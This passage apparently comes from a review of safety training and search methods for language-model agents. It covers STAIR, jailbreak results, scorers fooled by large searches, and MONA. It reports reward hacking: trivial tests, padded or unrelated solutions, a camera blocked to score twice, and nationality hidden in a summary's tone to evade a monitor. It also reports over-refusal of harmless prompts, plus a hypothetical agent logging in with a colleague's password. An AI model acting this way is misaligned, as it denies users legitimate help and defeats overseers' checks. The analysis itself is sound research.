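Beam search raised the StrongReject score to 0.94. Ordinary DPO on the full set of labelled examples reached only 0.51 and lowered the AlpacaEval score to 15.3%. But 0.25 of the 0.47 points that STAIR gained on StrongReject without beam search came from fine-tuning on GPT-4o's step-by-step answers, before the model had done any search.

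Some scores fell as training continued. InfoFlow dropped from 0.80 to 0.74 over the last two rounds, AdvGLUE ended slightly below its level after fine-tuning, and HHH fell in the third round. All three stayed above the base model's scores. With Qwen2-7B, StrongReject rose from 0.38 to 0.85, but InfoFlow fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round, and accuracy on GSM8K ended at 85.8%, below the base model's 87.5%. The InfoFlow losses may come from excessive refusals, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is why another method, SACPO, did badly on that test.

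They also compared ways of training on the same search trees, using one round and equal numbers of examples.

| Training after fine-tuning | StrongReject | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 31.2% |
| Imitating whole answers | 0.62 | 28.1% |
| Pairs of whole answers | 0.67 | 32.9% |
| Pairs of steps | 0.70 | 34.5% |

Training on pairs of steps worked best, but its lead over training on pairs of whole answers was only 0.03. Imitation made both scores worse, whereas it raised success rates in Putta and colleagues' web-agent experiments.

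Repeating the search mattered more than the choice between steps and whole answers. When Zhang and colleagues collected data on all the prompts in a single round, the model scored 0.73 on StrongReject, compared with 0.88 after three rounds. Training three times as long on the first round's data gave only 0.67.

### An outside test

Zhang and colleagues report that after three rounds, both models refused 99% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, another safety test. XSTest also contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a running computer program. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, tested whether models answer such harmless prompts. The base Llama model answered 93.6% of them and the STAIR model only 64.0%. Across three such tests, the average rate fell from 93.3% to 77.0%. Average scores on general reasoning hardly changed,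 at 61.9% and 61.4%.

Cao, Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss. The training data may be partly responsible. Zhang and colleagues filtered the safety prompts to keep only truly harmful ones and took the ordinary prompts from a general set, so the model may have seen few harmless requests that sound dangerous. The self-rating could also contribute. If the model wrongly labels a helpful answer as unsafe with probability p, the average reward for helping is 3 − 6p, which is less than the reward of 1 for a refusal once p exceeds 1/3.

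In the same test, STAIR's resistance to jailbreaks depended on the attack and the judge. One attack, PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly until it works. The classifier Llama Guard rated 68% of the STAIR model's answers as safe when the attacker had prepared its prompts against GPT-4o-mini. The figure fell to 42% when the attacker adapted its prompts to the STAIR model itself, compared with 26% for the base model. HarmBench's classifier rated 88% of the STAIR model's answers to the adapted attack as safe.

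### A safety score that reads only the final answer

STAIR scores each step by the final answers it leads to. The model's safety rating covers the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning in between. A branch whose reasoning contains detailed instructions for a harmful act, but whose final answer is a refusal, gets the same safety score as a branch that refuses from the start.

This may be acceptable for a chatbot if users see only the final answer, but for an agent it would miss the kind of violation in Plan B. Suppose delivering the quarterly report counts as safe and helpful (R = 3) and failing to get it counts as safe but unhelpful (R = 1).

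| Plan | Average reward from the final answer | Average reward if the login counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A: ask the supplier | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| B: use the colleague's password | 2.90 | −2.90 |
| C: ask the colleague first | 2.60 | 2.60 |

The search would choose B in the first case and C in the second. The formula can therefore handle this choice if S covers the whole path, but averaging could still lead the search to choose wrongly. Suppose again that the colleague is away a tenth of the time and the agent then uses the password. Asking the colleague would have an average reward of 2.21, slightly above the 2.20 for asking the supplier, so the search would prefer a first step that leads to a forbidden login one time in ten.

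Later work also scores the reasoning. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes a training method that uses separate safety scores for the reasoning and the final answer. In tests with one model, 7.6% of the reasoning was unsafe with this method, compared with 24.8% with SafeKey, an earlier method. Compliance with harmless requests was almost the same (81.0% and 80.0%). Cao, Xu and colleagues have their model draft a summary of its intended answer and check it before replying. One version of their training rewards safety in both the draft and the reply. Both methods train the model to write safer reasoning, so they risk teaching it to hide unsafe thoughts.

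The evidence for STAIR is also limited to two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and to chat and question-answering tests. The benchmark scores don't depend on the model's own ratings, so they show that the training helped against the tested jailbreaks despite any rating errors. But a model that fails to recognise a kind of harm will label it as safe in its own training data, and further rounds of training can't correct this without outside information.

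*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies step-level training to search agents, which can split a harmful request into queries that look innocent one at a time. In runs that end in a harmful answer, it selects the first risky step, later risky steps and the answer itself. The original model then writes a safer alternative to each, and the two versions form a DPO pair. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of harmful answers on three tests fell from 52.1% for the untrained agent to 18.0%, while the share of exactly correct answers to ordinary questions rose from 28.4% to 35.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful rate fell from 27.3% to 14.6%. Training on pairs of final answers alone gave a worse balance of safety and usefulness. The trained Qwen agent's harmful rate was higher under other judges, at 24.9% with Qwen3-Max and 27.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both still ranked it safest among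 the agents compared. The agents searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, so these results don't show how they would behave on the open web. COMPASS labels a step as risky mainly because it is likely to lead to a harmful answer, so it could overlook a forbidden step that leads to a harmless answer.

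## What happens when search and training push against the scorer

Developers usually measure a step scorer's error rate on a fixed set of ordinary steps. A search generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, and training then makes similar candidates more common. Both processes favour candidates the scorer overrates, so a scorer with a low error rate on the fixed set may still let many violations through.

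### From one candidate to a hundred

Suppose that 20% of an agent's candidate plans contain a violation, and that the scorer misses 5% of those and passes every acceptable plan. Any one candidate is then a missed violation with probability 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the candidates are independent, the chance that N of them include at least one missed violation is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

For 100 candidates this is 63%. Whether the search then picks the violation depends on the outcome scores.

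| Candidates | At least one missed violation | Search picks one, if violations look no more successful | Search picks one, if violations look somewhat more successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2% | 4% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.2% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.2% | 17% |

In the last column, outcome scores follow a normal distribution, and violations score one standard deviation higher on average. If violations always look more successful, as the login in Plan B does (0.95 against 0.80), the search picks a violation whenever one gets through, so the second column applies. A larger search is therefore dangerous when breaking the rules helps the agent succeed, but the number of candidates hardly matters when it doesn't.

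To keep the risk at 1% with 100 candidates in the worst case, the scorer could miss only 0.05% of violations, a hundredth of the original rate. TS-Guard, the model trained to judge single actions, missed 11% of the unsafe calls in AgentDojo. At that rate, the risk with 100 candidates would be 89%.

These figures assume that the scorer's misses are independent. Suppose instead that it misses every violation on 5% of tasks and none on the others. The average miss rate is still 5%, and a single candidate still gets a violation through 1% of the time. With 100 candidates the risk rises only to about 5%, because the scorer catches every violation on the other 95% of tasks. But on the affected tasks the search almost always ends in a violation, and scoring the same plan again doesn't help. If the scorer misses half the violations on 10% of tasks, the risk levels off at 10%. When misses are correlated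 in this way, a larger search can't raise the risk above the share of tasks on which the scorer misses violations.

### More candidates for a robot arm

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with a safety score and a task score. The model turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision it proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier predicts each sequence's result in a physics simulator, then adds a safety score and a task-progress score with equal weights. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps, and the process repeats.

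Khattar and colleagues added errors to the verifier's predictions. In one version, they shifted the predicted positions of objects by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They left the environment in which the robot acted unchanged, so they could score each chosen movement again without the errors. They ran 60 tasks ten times each under every condition.

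| | One candidate | 75 candidates, imperfect verifier | 75 candidates, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Episode with a violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

More candidates still helped on average, but most of the safety gain disappeared with the imperfect verifier. On some tasks, a larger search increased violations. In the hardest tasks near a simulated human hand, where the verifier overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. In a banana-placing task, they rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they show the effect clearly, and the banana figures come from only ten episodes per setting.

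Their analysis of single decisions is closer to the calculation above. It separates violations the verifier predicted but accepted for the sake of progress from those it failed to predict. A prohibition removes only the first kind. To count the second kind, they took saved decisions with 75 candidates each, discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, and chose among the rest by task score. This rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when they used only the first five candidates, and in 161 when they used all 75.

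Unsafe choices rose by a factor of 1.7 while candidates rose by a factor of 15. If missed violations were rare and independent, and always had the best task score, unsafe choices would have risen almost in proportion to candidates. The misses were therefore probably correlated, or the missed violations often looked no more successful than the safe actions. Even so, a strict ban on predicted violations became less effective as the search grew.

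### Smaller searches and softer choices

The simplest remedy is to generate fewer candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection gets stronger, the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When it rises and then falls, the best number of candidates is the one at which the true reward peaks. To find that number, developers need accurate verdicts for at least a sample of the chosen plans, because the scorer's ratings keep rising after the true reward starts to fall.

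A search can also choose at random among the candidates, with better chances for those with higher scores:

probability of candidate i ∝ exp( β · scoreᵢ / σ )

Here σ measures how much the scores usually vary, and a larger β favours the top candidate more strongly. With 75 candidates and a verifier that underestimated how strongly the arm would respond, Khattar and colleagues reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% this way, and safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0%. With errors in the object positions, the best setting reduced violations only from 9.8% to 8.2%. No single β worked best for every kind of error.

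The softer rule helps most when overrated candidates are rare. Suppose the scorer has missed one login with an outcome score of 0.95, and the other 99 candidates are acceptable plans that score 0.80. A search that takes the highest score always picks the login. With β/σ = 10, the softer rule picks it about 4% of the time. But if the only two candidates are the login and Plan C, the softer rule picks the login 82% of the time.

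A third method lowers the scores of unfamiliar candidates, on which the scorer is more likely to be wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the predictor does badly on a new response, the search treats this as a sign of uncertainty and subtracts a penalty from the score. In the paper's tests, as the number of candidates increased, the results of ordinary selection improved and then got worse, while those of the cautious version kept improving. But a violation can look familiar. Copying a line of text and pasting it into a login form is a familiar sequence, so the penalty may not help when the scorer misses Plan B.

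Larger searches can also lose good branches. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared repeated sampling with beam search by measuring how often at least one finished solution was correct. On one of their tests, beam search with a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points better when each method produced a single solution. It had fallen behind at 16 solutions and was about 5 points worse at 32. In 77% to 89% of the failures they traced in searches guided by a model of expected success, the search had generated one or more promising partial solutions and then pruned them all.

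The comparison favours repeated sampling somewhat, because a user would still have to find the correct solution among the 32. The errors also concern correctness, so they correspond to false alarms in a search that checks means. The gap was larger on harder problems and on problems unlike the training data. The scorer may therefore be less reliable on unusual tasks that require a large search, where the agent depends on it most.

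### Training against a scorer with known errors

Search doesn't change how likely the agent is to propose a given candidate, but training makes a candidate that fools the scorer more likely on the next attempt. Suppose training raises the share of the agent's candidates that contain a violation the scorer misses from 1% to 30%. The probability that at least one of three candidates contains such a violation is then 1 − 0.7³ = 66%, slightly higher than the 63% for 100 candidates before training.

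To see which scoring errors cause this, researchers need to know the true quality of everything the model writes during training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting in which a program can calculate that quality. Their model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. The policy is a list of rules over ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that determines each decision.

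The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of the cited features that matter to the decision, and recall is the share of a sufficient set of features that the explanation covers. If three features determine the decision and the model cites those three plus five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the score is 0.55.

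Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of this scorer. One checks only whether the model names the right decision. A second checks whether the cited features are sufficient, and a third measures recall alone, so neither penalizes irrelevant features. Of the other four, one misreads which features the model cited, one treats related features as the same, one uses a policy with a rule missing, and one has a language model identify the cited features.

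Before training, they measured how often each scorer preferred the worse of two explanations. Then they trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each scorer. The model started with a true score of 0.73. Two figures in the last column come from two separate runs.

| Scorer used in training | Wrong preferences before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
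| One rule missing | 2% to 4%, depending on the rule | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Related features merged | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Language-model judge | 9% | 0.87 |
| Recall only | 13% | 0.69 |
| Features misread 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Sufficiency only | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Decision only | 50% | 0.71 |

The problem was clearest with the sufficiency scorer, which gave the trained model 0.94 in the first run when the true score was 0.67. The model had learned to cite more features because extra features never lowered its reward. The recall scorer had a similar effect. With the scorer that checked only the decision, almost every answer soon got full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Misread features made the training signal noisy but did not lead the model to cite more features.

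In one run with one language-model judge, the judge did no measurable harm, although its scores were too high at the start of training. It usually ranked explanations in the right order, and the training method depends mainly on the ranking.

Across the 13 runs with damaged scorers, the loss of true score roughly followed

damage ≈ b · s · u

where s is the rate of wrong preferences and u is the share of training steps with a usable signal. The constant b was 1.81 for optimistic scorers, which rate explanations too highly on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, an optimistic scorer would cost about 0.22 and a pessimistic one about 0.09. Developers can measure s without training and estimate u from a short trial.

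The damage was smaller in a second software implementation. The average loss from the sufficiency scorer was 0.22 in the original setup, but only between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten new runs. The scorer still did harm in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and optimistic scorers again did more damage for the same rate of wrong preferences. A developer can use this kind of audit as a warning that a scorer is risky, but not to predict how much harm it will do.

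For a scorer of means, an optimistic error is a missed violation and a pessimistic error is a false alarm. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring on the pessimistic side, although they cite work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones. Their averages could also hide a serious failure. The scorer with a missing rule did little harm overall, but if that rule is the one against using other people's accounts, an agent could learn to use them while its average score stayed high.

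### How to audit a scorer under pressure

A developer could adapt the audit to the report example by collecting pairs such as Plans B and C, where a person has already decided which plan is acceptable. How often the scorer prefers the wrong plan matters more than its average error. But an audit on prepared examples covers only the violations someone thought of, and the agent changes during training.

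It therefore makes sense to audit the plans the search chooses. In the opening calculation, a person who reads 100 random candidates finds one missed violation on average, and finds none 37% of the time. If plans with missed violations always look more successful than the rest, 63% of the plans chosen from groups of 100 contain one. A person who reads five chosen plans, each from a different task, then has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

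Such an audit has to continue throughout training, because a failure can appear late. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with several language-model scorers. With a scorer that judged only the final answer, training went smoothly until step 400, then accuracy collapsed.

### Longer, shorter and unrelated solutions

Rahman and colleagues mainly used a process reward model that comments on every step before giving a final verdict on the solution. The model being trained learned different ways to raise its reward, depending on how they converted these judgements into a score.

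| Reward | What the model learned to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict, with no limit on the format | Add a different problem that it could solve | Full reward, with test accuracy near zero |
| 40% for the share of correct steps, 60% for the final verdict | Split simple calculations into many steps | One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 |
| Reward for each step, divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution in a single step | Full step reward for one step marked correct |

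The second result comes from averaging, because extra correct steps dilute an error. Extra steps also helped because the scorer found fewer of the errors in long solutions. In an agent, the third reward would favour a single program that searches the messages, logs in and downloads the file.

Rahman and colleagues prevented the first problem by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. With this rule and a reward based on the final verdict, the model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on the correct answers. This suggests that a learned process score can remain useful during training, at least for a while, if developers close the loopholes they find. Loopholes are easier to notice in mathematics because developers can compare the rising reward with accuracy on problems with known answers. To check a score that judges permission, they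 would need separate verdicts from people or access records.

### An exact check before the learned score

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives an exact check priority over the process reward model. The model in training writes several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answers. If some are right and some are wrong, only this check determines what the model learns. When every answer is wrong, the check cannot rank the solutions, so the process reward model takes over. Before training, the smaller of the paper's two models got every answer wrong on 46% of the problems in one training set.

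When they compared this method with training on the product of the step scores alone, the process reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The problems were chosen for being hard, and every method produced almost no correct answers on them, so the flat line alone is weak evidence. A comparison with a second process reward model that was not used in training is more informative.

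| Training method | Score from the training reward model | Score from the other reward model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first method learned to produce what one scorer rated highly, and the second scorer rated the results far lower. A developer could make the same comparison to check a scorer of means. If an agent's acceptability rating rises under the scorer used in training but falls under another, the agent has probably learned to get high ratings from the training scorer.

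With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on the product of step scores alone gave 14.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Adding the exact check raised this to 39.6%, about the same as the 39.8% from the exact check alone. The full VeriGate method reached 41.6%. Most of the improvement over step scores alone came from ignoring them whenever the exact check was decisive, and the step-level feedback added less.

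VeriGate also compares the scores of steps within a group of solutions:

advantage = ( score − group average ) / group standard deviation

A style that raises every score in the group by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, so training does not reward it, but training still rewards a style that raises the scores of only some solutions. If an agent persuades the scorer in one plan out of eight, that plan gains an advantage over the other seven.

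In the quarterly report example, an exact check of the outcome would make the problem worse. If only some of the agent's plans delivered the report, that check alone would decide between them, and the login would get full credit whenever it worked. The exact check has to cover permission instead. For example, a program could compare the account used in each login with the user's identity and reject any plan where they differ without a recorded agreement. The learned scorer would then judge only the plans that passed. However hard the agent searched, catching this kind of violation would no longer depend on the learned scorer, but the program would not protect against violations that nobody can write an exact check for, such as misleading the colleague.

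### Whether to search for highly rated plans at all

Some argue that these remedies leave the underlying mistake in place, which is to build an agent that aims for a high rating. Such an agent picks the plan p with the highest rating(p), but some plans are rated too high. If the agent has k options at each of h steps, there are kʰ plans, so ten options and ten steps give ten billion. Even very rare rating errors will occur somewhere among so many plans, and the search favours the most overrated ones. A capable agent could understand that a plan only fools the evaluator and still choose it, because its aim is a high rating.

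Search will find the inputs on which the evaluator is wrong, even when the evaluator is a calculation inside the agent that no outside event can alter. This differs from an agent tampering with a physical sensor or bribing a supervisor. Open-ended tasks are harder in this respect than games because many more things can happen in them.

The proposed alternative is an agent that cares about what the rating is meant to measure, in this case whether the colleague agreed, rather than about the rating. If this agent thought of a misleading message that would convince the scorer that the colleague had agreed, it would see a reason not to send it, whereas an agent that optimises the rating would see a reason to send it. On this view, the agent that cares about the agreement can also have somewhat inaccurate values without disaster, because it isn't looking for the cases where they go wrong.

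Comparing two or three plans, as realistic agents do, is safer than comparing billions only if the process that generated the plans was not itself selecting for high ratings. The plans are not random, and an agent that has trained on a scorer's ratings may propose three plans that all exploit the same scoring error.

A similar reply applies to the proposed alternative. Developers have to instil the right values with imperfect information, and they may reward something that is only close to what they intend. Suppose that during training the agent sometimes gets access by wearing the colleague down with repeated requests, and the developers count this as agreement. The agent may learn to value getting a "yes" instead of willing consent, and then pursue that with all its ability. Even an agent with roughly the right values will meet borderline cases, such as a colleague who answers "I suppose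 so", and a strong preference for finishing the task gives it a reason to treat such answers as consent. The comparison then depends on whether the evaluator or the values are easier to get right, which neither argument settles.

The evaluator can have errors as long as the agent can't find and use them, so how good it must be depends on the agent. The robot experiments also show that errors can surface even when the agent isn't trying to fool the verifier. The model proposed movements from a fixed distribution that didn't depend on the verifier, and choosing the highest-scoring movement was enough to expose the verifier's errors.

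### Approval for each step, without later results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train on ratings that removes part of this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it. At step i, the agent learns to maximise

rᵢ + expected value of ( rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + … )

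leaving aside any discount on later rewards. With MONA, it learns to maximise only

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

where the approval is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In the report example, ordinary training would reinforce searching the colleague's old messages, because doing so leads to the password and then to the report with probability 0.95. With MONA, the later success adds nothing, and searching the messages is rewarded only by the overseer's approval. That approval will be low if the overseer sees no good reason for the search, even if no one realises that it is the first part of a forbidden plan.

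Farquhar and colleagues call such a plan multi-step reward hacking if it needs at least two steps that would not have earned the high return separately. They tested MONA against ordinary training in three settings, and gave both the same step rewards in each.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that made the second step easy. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the separate tests. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

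In the second, a model summarises a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's decisions changed, but the MONA model's did not.

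The monitor had little to do with this result. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

The third setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Agents learned this trick when they had a longer planning horizon, but not when they planned only one step ahead. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but at each noise level they tested, at least one horizon gave good results without the trick.

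### Why rollouts undo the protection

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested a shortcut for the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model makes the decision from the summary, and the result of that decision serves as the approval. The model again learned to put hidden signals in its summaries, using a tone that influenced the frozen copy, even though no later version of the model in training was involved.

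This conflicts with most of the tree-search training described so far, which takes its values from rollouts and the backup. Preference pairs built from those values give searching the messages credit for the login that follows, even if training then handles each step separately. To get MONA's protection, a developer would have to label the chosen and rejected actions from the state and the proposed actions alone, before anyone has seen where the branches lead. The developer could still take the alternatives from the tree, but could not use its outcome values to choose between them.

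MONA also doesn't prevent violations that take only one step. If the overseer approves of logging in with the password, the agent learns to do it. In the programming task, a model could still read the tests and write code that only returns the expected answers, all in one step. According to the paper's theorem, the agent loses any incentive to influence later states and rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by describing an action misleadingly. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately, and combining MONA with other methods for catching bad single steps.

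### How much ability the agent would lose

An agent that never learns from later results will miss strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. They argue that MONA can still exceed human performance, because an overseer may recognise a good action it would not have thought of.

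The loss could extend well beyond brilliant surprises. Suppose that in the middle of a long accounting project, the agent proposes to ask a supplier which exchange rate it used last March. This may be the one question that resolves a discrepancy, or it may be pointless, and an overseer who hasn't followed the project can't tell which. The agent learns to propose whatever gets the most approval, so the overseer has to rate this question above hundreds of others that sound equally sensible but lead nowhere. In the worst case, the overseer has to repeat much of the work to judge well. The loss is greatest for actions that gather information, because their value often depends on a hunch that the agent can't easily explain.

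Predicting approval also raises a safety concern. The agent has to predict what the overseer expects to happen, so it may develop aims about later results even though training never rewarded them. MONA removes one source of such aims, but they may still arise from others. Agents may also learn to write explanations that are more persuasive than accurate, although this is less dangerous than learning to take harmful actions in the world.

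The experiments give little evidence of how much performance MONA would lose on long projects. Two of the three have only two steps, and in the third the approval came from a policy that already solved the task, with noise added later. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025 and advised trying better monitoring first. They also warned that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

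Judging only whether a step is permitted would be easier, because an overseer can see that the agent may ask the question about exchange rates without knowing whether it will help. A developer could therefore have the overseer judge in advance whether each step is permitted and use actual results to judge whether it was useful, which would preserve more of the agent's ability. But earlier steps would again get credit for later results, so the agent could learn a sequence of individually permitted steps that together achieve something the overseer would have forbidden.
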